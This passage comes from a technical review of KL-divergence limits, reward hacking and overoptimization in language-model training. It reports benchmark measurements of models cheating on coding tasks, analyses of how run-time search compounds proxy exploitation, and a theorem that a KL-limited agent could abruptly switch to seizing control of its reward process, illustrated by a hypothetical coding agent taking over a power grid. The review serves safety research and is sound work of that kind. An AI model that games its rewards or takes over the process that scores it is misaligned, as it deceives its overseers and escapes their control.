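| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining, but R1-Zero went through extensive reinforcement learning while V3 mostly learned from example answers. Comparing them gives good evidence that post-training matters. But their post-training differed as a whole, and Thaman does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. Capability alone does not explain the rates, since o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved almost the same share of tasks.

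All 13 models cheated more on the hard tasks, although the increases for the two that never cheated on the easy tasks are too small to be conclusive individually. A clean record on easy tasks is thus weak evidence that a model won't cheat on harder ones. Thaman also closed the most obvious shortcuts, which reduced the overall cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with no significant loss in tasks solved.

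Other comparisons found mixed trends. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, while o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates than other models on ambiguous problems, though there were only nine of these. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the cheating problem that users reported in earlier ones. However, it tested only one recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 20 tasks, which is too little evidence to rule out rare cheating.

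A falling rate of cheating also does not necessarily mean less harm. On science questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that weaker models cheated more often when they couldn't solve a problem, but when stronger models cheated, the benchmark was more likely to mark their answers correct. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games, found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

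Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to get worse as models improve. They argue that a proxy compresses many human aims into one number, so good and bad behaviour can earn the same score, and a stronger optimizer finds whichever is easier. The measurements suggest that this account is incomplete, because honest work also gets easier for better models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) observed something similar during training. In two small models, cheating began when the true reward stopped improving, and in two others it began as the true reward fell. Greater capability may make cheating less common on today's tasks but more common on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, which is where developers want to use it.

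### Whether these models had a KL limit

To use these rates as evidence about a conservatism setting, we would need to know whether each developer applied one, how strict it was, and which reference policy it used. Thaman grouped the models by how heavily their training relied on reinforcement learning, not by KL coefficient or divergence, so the rise from GPT-4o to o3 could reflect harder optimization under the same limit, a looser limit, or no limit.

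Developers of open models reveal more. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 left out the KL penalty when training on checkable tasks, as *DAPO* did, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it. When a fixed rule checked the maths answers, a KL penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52% to 44% and made almost no difference to the larger model. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm originally included a KL penalty, so R1-Zero may well have had one. For a comparison, developers would have to report the divergence that the model reached as well as β, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward and on any resets.

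### The missing experiment

None of these studies held the base policy, the proxy and the KL limit fixed while improving only the search. Rafailov and colleagues kept β fixed while increasing model size, but this also changed the base policy. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal divergence, but comparing two optimizers doesn't show a trend as optimization gets stronger. Yu and colleagues kept a penalty fixed while raising the number of draws to 512, but it was a pessimism penalty, not a KL limit.

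Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They would choose one base policy, one flawed reward model and a budget, such as 10 nats, then train with increasingly effective algorithms that all stop at that budget. If the gold reward fell as the algorithms found more proxy reward, designers would have to shrink the budget as optimizers improved. If the gold reward kept rising, they could keep the budget fixed, at least for optimizers of the strengths tested.

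To test reach, someone would have to train an agent under a fixed limit, give it new tools or better knowledge, and measure what the same limit then allows. Pan and colleagues gave agents better information and finer control but did not limit their behaviour, and Thaman gave all the models the same tools.

These experiments could miss the worst failures. One catastrophic answer in a million hardly changes the average gold reward. A gold reward model also leaves out the mistakes of the human raters it replaces, so the experiments can't show what happens when an optimizer exploits those mistakes. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that are.

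## Does search at run time add to the pressure that training already applied?

A KL budget limits how far training may move a model from its base policy, but it doesn't cover what the company does with the model afterwards. Once the research assistant is in use, the company might generate 64 answers to each question and keep the one the reward model scores highest. It might also use a scorer to steer the assistant at every step, let the assistant retry until a checker accepts its answer, or rewrite its instructions until its scores improve. Each of these methods searches further for proxy reward, starting from the trained policy.

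### How selection adds to training

Like a quantilizer, best-of-n caps the density ratio, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the policy being sampled. The ratio approaches n for a rare answer that the scorer ranks above all others.

The density ratios from training and run-time selection multiply. If training kept every ratio at or below 100, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would, best-of-64 selection could make an answer up to 6,400 times as likely as under the base policy. The probability of a catastrophe could rise from one in a million under the base policy to one in 10,000 after training and 64 in 10,000 after selection. To keep the overall ratio at or below 100, the company would have to lower its training cap from 100 to about 1.6.

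The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the policy it samples is ln n − (n−1)/n, which Gao and colleagues used. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a policy writes one of two outputs with equal probability, and the scorer prefers one. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when draws seldom repeat. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, it overstates the divergence of best-of-64 by at most 0.008 nats. For long answers, best-of-64 therefore adds about 3.2 nats relative to the trained policy.

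The cap makes best-of-n alone much milder than a KL budget of the same size. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the Rényi divergence of best-of-n. At order 2, the bound is ln(n²/(2n−1)), or 3.5 nats for n = 64.

The danger comes from combining the two, because KL divergences don't simply add. Let π_t be the trained policy and π_s the policy after selection. Then

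KL(π_s ‖ π₀) = KL(π_s ‖ π_t) + E_π_s[ ln(π_t/π₀) ].

The last term averages the log density ratio from training over the answers that selection keeps. The KL divergence that the company measured during training averages the same ratio over all the answers the trained policy produces. If the same proxy guides both stages, selection tends to keep the answers that training favoured, so the last term is usually larger than the measured KL divergence.

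Suppose training used a KL budget of 1 nat in the worst possible way and raised the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to 0.095. If the scorer ranks that catastrophe highest, best-of-64 raises the probability to 0.998. The final policy is then 2.3 nats from the trained policy. Adding training's 1 nat gives 3.3, but the final policy is actually 13.8 nats from the base. A policy within 3.3 nats of the base could have raised the probability to only 0.28. Capping the density ratio between the trained policy and the base prevents this. If training kept every ratio at or below 100, it contributes at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats to the total, and best-of-64 adds at most 3.2, so the final policy is at most 7.8 nats from the base.

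### Steps, retries and prompts

A scorer can also guide the assistant while it writes. In a simple tree search, the assistant generates eight continuations at each step, keeps the best one and continues from it. Over 20 steps it draws 160 continuations. Its KL divergence is bounded by 20 times the best-of-8 bound, or 24 nats, and the density ratio can reach 8²⁰, about 10¹⁸. Choosing the best of 160 complete answers would limit the divergence to 4.1 nats and the ratio to 160. Quantilizing at every step had the same problem. Developers have a reason to accept it, since Beirami and colleagues report that selecting block by block generally gives similar tradeoffs between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates.

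When a system retries until a checker accepts its answer, the number of attempts, n, is not fixed. The final answer follows the trained policy's distribution over acceptable answers, so each acceptable answer becomes more likely by a factor of one over the acceptance rate. That factor is 2 if the checker accepts half of all attempts and 10,000 if it accepts one in 10,000. The amount of search therefore depends on the difficulty of the task, unless the company also limits the number of attempts.

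*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the KL divergence from the base policy, averaged over tasks, to compare changes to weights, selection among outputs and changes to persistent prompts. Prompts are harder to account for because a limit on their length gives no useful bound on this divergence. A one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition may do very little.

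When the divergence d has been measured, a bound from Wahi applies to all three methods. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M·√(d/2). When the proxy and the true reward both run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2. The average error can then change by at most 0.2 at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the bound is 2, the largest change possible anyway, so it offers no protection against best-of-20 or anything stronger.

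Wahi also describes a prompt optimizer in a production system that raised a judge's pass rate for one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, without making the system any more precise at identifying defects. The best-of-n bounds apply relative to the prompted policy, so they do not limit how common a prompt can make an exploit before selection begins. If a new prompt raises the rate of an exploit from one in 1,000 to one in 50, and the scorer ranks the exploit above everything else, best-of-64 returns it 73% of the time instead of 6%.

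### Two rounds against the same proxy

The combined effect is easy to calculate when both stages reweight answers exponentially. Training with a KL penalty has its optimum at π₀ · exp(r̂/β₁), normalized. If selection then multiplies each probability by exp(r̂/β₂), the exponents add, and the result is the best policy for a single coefficient β with

1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂.

Training at β = 1 followed by selection at β = 0.5 is therefore equivalent to training at β = 1/3. In the earlier example, the base policy invented citations in 1% of answers, and an invented citation earned one extra point. Training at β = 1 raises the rate to 2.7%, and selection at β = 0.5 then raises it to 17%.

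Soft best-of-n approximates this kind of selection. It draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), so a higher score makes an answer more likely to be picked but doesn't guarantee it. The approximation error shrinks roughly as 1/n, according to Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino's *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026). Real training may stop well short of its optimum, which would make the combined policy less extreme than the formula predicts.

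In ordinary best-of-n, the best of eight answers that were each already the best of eight is the best of 64. Some developers train a model to imitate best-of-n, and if the imitation is perfect, running best-of-8 on a model trained on best-of-8 gives best-of-64. The bound on KL divergence from the original model is 1.2 nats for best-of-8 and 3.2 nats for best-of-64, so here too the total is more than the 2.4 nats that adding the two stages would give.

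Wahi's paper contains a small example that shows what this can do to true reward. The policy has five possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The proxy's scores are nearly right for the common outputs but far too high for the two rare ones. The base policy's average true reward is 0.31. Selection raises it to a peak of 0.68 at best-of-8. With more samples, selection increasingly picks output e, and the average falls towards 0.10.

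Suppose the company trains a model to imitate best-of-8 and measures a true reward of 0.68. In a separate test, the base policy with best-of-8 at run time also scores 0.68. If the company then deploys the trained model with best-of-8, the combination is equivalent to best-of-64, and the true reward is 0.35, barely better than the untrained model's, even though each component passed its own test at its best setting. Better training can cause the same failure even if the run-time n doesn't change, because the best run-time n falls from 4 when training is equivalent to best-of-2 to 1 when it is equivalent to best-of-8.

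The damage depends on where the proxy's errors are. When Wahi tried another proxy, which overrates the most common output, a, selection lowered true reward from the start. A stand-in for prompting, which could only shift probability along one fixed direction, ended at a true reward of 0.60 under the proxy in the table but 0.04 under the other. Moving only a short distance doesn't protect a policy if the exploit is already common nearby. Wahi uses such cases to argue that distance alone doesn't show which of the three methods is most vulnerable.

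### More search against a flawed scorer

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when only the run-time search gets stronger. They prove that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as search increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold.

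Soft best-of-n reaches that threshold, where true reward stops rising, when the proxy and the true reward are no longer correlated among the answers it selects. Beyond that point, favouring higher proxy scores more strongly brings in worse answers. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the setting at which true reward stops rising.

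They tested tuned soft selection on 60,000 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model to a single summarization prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the highest-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When only the top 5% of answers were affected, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they used a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. The proxies were reward models with 44 million parameters, some trained on comparisons with 25% of the labels wrong. Where true reward peaked and then fell, tuned soft selection reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

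HedgeTune needs samples of the true reward, which designers lack. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger but more expensive judge for a one-time calibration. But the calibrated setting is specific to the policy that produced the samples, so the company would have to repeat the calibration after further training.

Checkers that only pass or fail an answer impose a different limit. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite Stroebl and colleagues' finding that wrong programs that pass the unit tests limit the benefit of generating more programs. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of attempts and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs. Then 69% of the programs that pass are correct. The system returns a correct program 55% of the time with ten attempts, and more attempts can't raise this above 69%. On a harder task that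 the model solves in 1% of attempts, the limit is 17%. Training against the same tests doesn't raise the limit, because the best policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of every passing program by the same factor.

Khattar and colleagues ran their own experiment on simulated robots. At each decision, a fixed policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a verifier simulated each one and chose the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress. They gave the verifier three kinds of error: noise of 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, simulated arms that responded too weakly, and simulated arms that responded too strongly. The table gives results over 60 tasks, averaged over the three errors.

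| | One proposal | 75 proposals, perfect verifier | 75 proposals, flawed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Safety violation | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

On average, more search with a flawed verifier helped a little, but most of the safety benefit disappeared. Some groups of tasks did much worse. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, when the arm responded too strongly in the verifier's simulation, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked these groups after seeing the results, so these figures exaggerate the typical effect, although the same pattern appeared after they added more runs.

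The counts of unsafe actions that the verifier predicted to be safe show the mechanism more clearly. As the number of proposals rose from 5 to 75, the number of such actions the robot chose rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. With position noise, the count rose from 95 to 161 under a rule that allowed only actions predicted to be safe. That comparison is less clean, because the researchers left out 268 decisions where none of the 5 proposals was acceptable under the rule. A filter based on the verifier's predictions can't remove any of these unsafe actions, since they were all predicted to be safe.

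Soft selection raised safe completion by about four percentage points for both kinds of arm error, but by only about one point under position noise. With the weak-arm error, safe completion reached 53.0%, compared with 49.8% for the perfect verifier. Soft selection may therefore also compensate for problems other than the verifier's mistakes, such as the limits of scoring only five steps ahead. No single softness setting was best for every kind of error.

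Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, replaced the simulator's scores with scores learned from people's preferences. Their planner sampled 256 action sequences close to those of a policy that imitated demonstrations, and a temperature controlled how strongly it favoured the highest-scoring ones. Harder search reduced the true reward by up to 76%, even though the scorers ordered 75% to 97% of held-out pairs correctly. The most accurate scorer, trained on 300 comparisons made by one of the researchers, gave the worst result. When the planner searched hard using that scorer, a robot arm never opened a drawer in 20 runs, while the imitating policy alone opened it every time.

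The safety of best-of-n also depended on how much data the scorer was trained on. With a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, choosing the best of 16 actions earned 530 points on the drawer task, compared with 755 for a single noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, choosing the best of n beat the single action at every n tested. On one other task, in which the arm opens a window, search helped at every amount of data.

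Accuracy on held-out pairs didn't predict how closely a scorer's scores tracked true reward on the planner's proposals. The scorer trained on 500 drawer comparisons ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true reward among the proposals. Another scorer had a correlation of 0.08 on its labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals. A company that wants to know whether its scorer can withstand run-time search therefore has to test it on what the trained policy now proposes.

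### When a different scorer helps

The company could use a different scorer at run time than in training. Under exponential reweighting, the final policy is then proportional to π₀ · exp(r̂₁/β₁ + r̂₂/β₂), so the two scorers act like a single scorer that sums their scores with weights 1/β₁ and 1/β₂. Their errors add with the same weights, so they offset each other only when they point in opposite directions.

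For example, training at β = 0.5 with a reward model that gives an invented citation one extra point raises the rate of invented citations from 1% to 7%. The table shows the rate after selection at β = 0.5 with three possible run-time scorers.

| Run-time scorer | Points for an invented citation | Rate after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up each source | −1 | 1% |
| Ignores citations | 0 | 7% |
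| Likes citations as much as the reward model | +1 | 36% |

A scorer that ignores citations neither worsens nor corrects this error, but it may add its own errors. Selection can undo the training proxy's mistakes only if the scorer can detect them and the trained policy still writes enough good answers. If training had led the policy to invent nearly every answer, 64 draws might not include an honest one.

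Wang and colleagues calculate how much several scorers help when their errors are correlated. In their model, scorers choose between two answers, and each scorer's margin in favour of the correct one has a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of σ. With m equally good scorers whose margins have correlation η, the best combination is right with probability Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If σ is 2, one scorer is right 69% of the time and sixteen independent scorers are right 98% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, sixteen scorers are right only 75% of the time, and adding more can't raise that above 76%.

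The researchers also tested combinations of scorers on grade-school maths. Four small language models rated up to 200 answers, and the researchers used 200 questions with known solutions to choose how much weight to give each model's ratings. When the weakest model wrote the answers, it was right 43.7% of the time on its own. Picking the highest-rated answer raised this to 59.4% with the best unweighted method and 62.8% with the calibrated weights. When the strongest model wrote the answers, all the methods were within a few points of its own 81.5%. The calibration sometimes gave a model a negative weight. In a separate multiple-choice test, the researchers made an artificial scorer that did worse than random guessing. Its best weight was also negative, because its preference was evidence against an answer. The calibration requires a source of correct answers.

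Bakshi and Bose provide the most direct evidence that the checker has to be independent. They prove that if we know only how widely the scorer's errors vary across the planner's proposals, no search can guarantee a gain once the errors vary as much as the scores do. When the errors vary less than that, the best guarantee comes from a χ² penalty much like the one Laidlaw and colleagues use, with a strength that depends on the size of the errors. Disagreement among five scorers trained on the same labels underestimated the errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

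They therefore estimated the errors by having someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. When the ranking came from the true reward, the calibrated planner opened the drawer in every run and kept about 94% of the imitating policy's reward. The test with people used the scorer trained on one researcher's comparisons. When that same researcher ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked them, the planner hardly searched and opened the drawer in all 10.

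Shared mistakes may not be the only reason for the difference. Both researchers called about 70% of the pairs ties, which made the scorer look better on the remaining, easier pairs. When Bakshi and Bose corrected for the ties, the planner calibrated by the first researcher also opened the drawer in all 10 runs. The comparison involves only one task and two people, but it fits their proof that a labeller who shares the scorer's errors can make the scorer look more accurate than it is.

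In the experiments by Khalaf, Khattar, Bakshi and their colleagues, the starting policy learned by imitation, not by maximizing the proxy that later guided the search. Researchers have only calculated what happens when a policy is trained against a reward model and then searched with the same one, which is the combination a company is most likely to deploy. They could test it by training several policies at different values of β and running best-of-n on each with the training proxy. If the formulas are right, the best n should fall as training gets stronger.

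## Does a stronger base model make the same KL budget safer or riskier?

When the company replaces its base model, the same KL budget permits a different set of policies, just as the same quantile gives a different guarantee. The new model may write fewer bad answers, which would make the budget safer. It may also be better at carrying out harmful plans, in which case the budget would allow some plans it used to rule out.

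### Why a better model might make the budget safer

A better base model needs less optimization to reach the same quality. If answer quality is Gaussian under the base policy with standard deviation σ, a gain of 2σ takes at least 2 nats and a gain of σ takes at least 0.5. A company whose new model starts one standard deviation closer to the quality it wants could therefore cut its budget from 2 nats to 0.5. This is a reason to shrink the budget rather than keep it at 2 nats, because an optimizer allowed 2 nats will normally use them even if 0.5 would have been enough.

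A better model may also assign less probability to bad outputs, which helps even with the same budget. Suppose the old model invents citations in 1% of answers and the new one in 0.1%. The worst policy within 1 nat of the old model invents them in 36% of answers. Within 1 nat of the new model, the worst policy does so in 22%. The worst case improves much less than the base model's tenfold improvement because KL depends on the logarithm of the density ratio.

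*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists larger policies among the proposed remedies for overoptimization, on the grounds that they have more room to increase reward at a small KL distance. The same property could also make a fixed KL budget riskier. If a larger policy gains more proxy reward per nat, it can exploit the proxy's errors more within the same budget.

### Two policies against one reward model

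To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner.

The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, most clearly under best-of-n. But both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. They also had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, which the researchers treat as a measure of how far the policy has exploited the reward model. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

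If this result holds generally, the company could keep the budget that worked best for its old model. The new model would give better answers at that budget and would not overoptimize any sooner. Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Korbak and colleagues, who showed that training with a KL penalty is equivalent to Bayesian inference with the base policy as the prior. A larger policy may be a more accurate prior about how people write, while the reward model, including its errors, reweights both priors in the same way.

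The evidence is limited, though. Gao and colleagues call the experiment brief, tested only two policy sizes, and say that a more careful study might find trends they missed. The larger policy also had a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps, so a company that trained both for a fixed number of steps would not be comparing them at equal KL. Average gold reward would also hide any change in the rate of rare catastrophes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) already cites the result to justify running experiments with a 410-million-parameter policy.

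### Comparisons across more model sizes

Later experiments disagree on what happens as the base model grows. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) come close to comparing model sizes at equal divergence. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. In some runs they replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, so nothing pulled the policy back towards its base.

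At the lower learning rates, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models moved steadily away from their base models without collapsing immediately. The 2.8-billion model overoptimized severely at similar KL values, with every bonus the researchers tried. They conclude that the safe KL budget depends on the model. With a KL penalty, the 2.8-billion model trained stably even at a learning rate at least ten times higher, and the 6.9-billion model was also stable and diverged only slightly from its base model.

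Oddly, the middle-sized model failed while the smaller and larger ones did not. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once and acknowledge that chance could explain part of the pattern. In the standard method they describe, the reward model also starts as a copy of the supervised policy, so the proxy reward probably changed with the model. The experiment is decent evidence that a budget may not transfer between models, but it doesn't establish a trend with size.

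Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models overoptimized less at the same β, but their result has a similar problem. In their training methods, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, which may be why it resisted overoptimization better. Gao and colleagues increased only the size of the policy in their experiments.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using the same proxy for each: GPT-4o-mini checked every answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models provided the reference score. All three policies reached similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, and the larger ones scored higher with the panel. But during training, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate at every size,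 so the larger models still exploited the checker about as much. The runs used the same training settings but may not have ended at the same KL divergence.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models hacked less, especially with a better reward, but even the lowest hacking rate it shows, for a 32-billion-parameter model, is 11.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, does not infer a general effect of size from published hacking rates, because the models also differ in training, prompting, architecture and tasks.

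Aouad and colleagues don't settle the question either. Their rule sets the budget from the number of preference comparisons and has no term for base model quality. Their theory assumes that the base policy carries no information about which answers are good, which fits a strong model less well than a weak one. In the experiments behind the rule, they varied the size of the reward model but sampled every answer from the same 4-billion-parameter policy.

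### What a harmful plan costs in nats

If the base policy carries out a plan with probability p, a policy that always carries it out must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats from the base policy. That minimum is 27.6 nats for a plan that the base policy carries out once in a trillion sessions and 9.2 nats for one that it carries out once in 10,000. A 10-nat budget is therefore enough to make the second plan certain, but not the first.

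A more competent base model can bring a harmful plan within the same KL budget, even if the model is no more inclined to attempt it. Suppose the coding agent can take over the electricity grid only by getting 20 steps right in a row. A base model that gets each step right 25% of the time succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, while one that gets each step right 63% of the time succeeds about once in 10,000.

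| Base probability of the plan | Nats to make it certain | Largest probability within 1 nat | Largest probability within 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a trillion | 27.6 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| one in a billion | 20.7 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| one in a million | 13.8 | 0.095 | 0.76 |
| one in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.16 | 1 |

The last column shows that 10 nats was never a safe budget in the worst case. Even when the base model's probability of carrying out the plan is one in a trillion, some policy within the budget carries it out 39% of the time. Improving the base model raises this worst-case probability from 39% to 100%, which is bad, but the increase is much smaller than the 100-million-fold change in base probability.

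A fixed KL penalty is more sensitive than a fixed KL budget to the plan's base probability. For example, say the plan earns 12 more points than ordinary behaviour and the penalty coefficient β is 1. If the plan's base probability is one in a trillion, the best policy carries it out once in 6 million sessions. If the base probability is one in 10,000, the best policy carries it out in 94% of sessions.

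The base probability also affects how easily training can discover the plan. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) define a base model's coverage coefficient as the largest density ratio between the best policy under a KL penalty and the base policy. If the best policy almost always gives one particular answer, the coefficient is about one divided by that answer's base probability. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that works by sampling from the model needs a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of this coefficient and exp(R/β), where R is the maximum reward.

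With a loose enough penalty, an algorithm might therefore need about a trillion samples to learn the takeover plan from the weaker model and about 10,000 from the stronger one. Foster and colleagues present coverage as an advantage of a good base model because it lets an algorithm learn useful answers from fewer samples. It does the same for harmful answers that the proxy scores highly. A company with a weak base model may have been safe mainly because its training runs were too small to find the worst policies its KL budget allowed.

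This protection depends on the proxy giving no reward until the plan is complete. If the proxy rewards progress, an optimizer can learn the steps one at a time. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, exploring over several turns makes the number of samples needed depend on the density ratio for each token instead of the ratio for the whole answer. In the 20-step example, the ratio for a single step is at most 4, even for the weaker model.

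### The base model and the person it imitates

So far, the harmful plan has had a known probability under the base policy. Cohen and colleagues ask what a KL limit guarantees if the base policy imitates people who would never carry out the plan.

Training the imitator reduces KL(person ‖ imitator), which is large only if the imitator assigns too little probability to things the person does. A KL budget limits KL(policy ‖ imitator). Even if both are tiny, KL(policy ‖ person) can be infinite, because a policy that copies the imitator may do things the person never does.

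Ordinary training does little to prevent this. If the person never invents a citation and the imitator does so in 1% of answers, KL(person ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats. If the imitator's rate is one in a million, the KL is a millionth of a nat. Cutting the rate further, to one in a trillion, would double the KL an optimizer needs to produce an invented citation every time, from 13.8 to 27.6 nats, but it would improve the imitator's training score by only that millionth of a nat. A base model can therefore become a much better predictor without increasing the KL needed for rare, harmful behaviour.

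### How an optimizer can exploit an unfamiliar situation

The paper's main theorem is about an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction, which predicts a person's actions by taking a weighted average over every predictor that a computer program could implement. Each extra bit of program length halves a predictor's starting weight, and the imitator updates the weights as the person acts.

Let U be the objective that the agent maximizes, such as the sum of its future rewards. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an event E happens for the first time, some policy comes arbitrarily close to the highest achievable value of U while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator.

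1. Take any predictor that the imitator considers. Construct a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens and then switches to the near-optimal policy.
2. The twin's program is longer by at most Δ bits, which is enough to describe U, the event E, one number related to the target value, and some fixed code for planning. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
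3. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the person can lower the twin's weight relative to the original's.
4. Adding up over all predictors, the twins hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. After E, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it.
5. The near-optimal policy is then at most Δ · ln 2 nats from the imitator. The theorem as printed divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.

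Cohen and Hutter's guarantee for a pessimistic agent also used twins, but those twins made the agent cautious. Here they let the optimizer behave this way, because the imitator can't rule out that the person would do the same in circumstances nobody has seen.

If Δ is 20 bits, the switch adds at most 13.9 nats of KL, whether the agent then acts for a hundred steps or a million. The agent can copy the imitator, which adds no KL, until a simple unprecedented event occurs, and then use its whole KL budget on the switch. This works whenever waiting doesn't reduce the reward much.

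The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often is, because an agent trying to secure maximum reward indefinitely has a reason to take control of the process that assigns the reward. They also assume the agent is clever enough to recognise this strategy.

The size of Δ is harder to judge. Cohen and colleagues describe the planning code as short, covering a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But a program of 100 ordinary characters takes up 800 bits, or 555 nats, far more than a 10-nat budget. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that 10 nats is too much, but it does show that the KL divergence needed to permanently abandon human-like behaviour is fixed, while a per-token limit allows more total divergence in longer sessions.

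### How slowly the safe budget grows with data

The theorem's bound doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so the bound alone doesn't justify a looser KL budget for an imitator trained on more data about the person. More data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new.

That effect is extremely weak. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "step T has arrived", which has never happened before when it occurs. Most 30-digit numbers take about 100 bits to describe, but a few, such as 10²⁹, take far fewer. However long the agent has been running, some later step number has a short description.

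If a computable rule raised the budget indefinitely as training data accumulated, even by one nat for each millionfold increase, the budget would therefore eventually exceed the complexity of the simplest upcoming event. Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows with the logarithm of the data, but they study a different kind of data and have a different goal. Their data are preference comparisons, which make the proxy more accurate, while Cohen and colleagues consider demonstrations, which make the base policy a better imitator. Aouad and colleagues choose the budget to get the most true reward on average, whereas Cohen and colleagues want to prevent the agent from reaching near-maximal proxy reward.

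Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure, because a limit on total variation distance would do worse, even if the base policy imitated a trusted person perfectly. Total variation distance measures how much probability the policy moves, so the agent would move all the probability it was allowed to onto reward-maximizing actions, including ones the person would never take. Under a KL limit, any action with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability.

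Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that real language models are far from Solomonoff induction. They argue that the idealized case still matters because it describes extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and models may move in that direction as they improve. On this view, a weak imitator might be too crude to represent the possibility that the agent it imitates will suddenly start to plan for reward, while a strong one would assign it some probability.

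### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in a real model, Mixtral 8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The original Mixtral model played the student and was also the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a small language model rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward.

They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy whose reward was high enough, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to stop this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built the agent so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a chosen budget, which they raised gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats.

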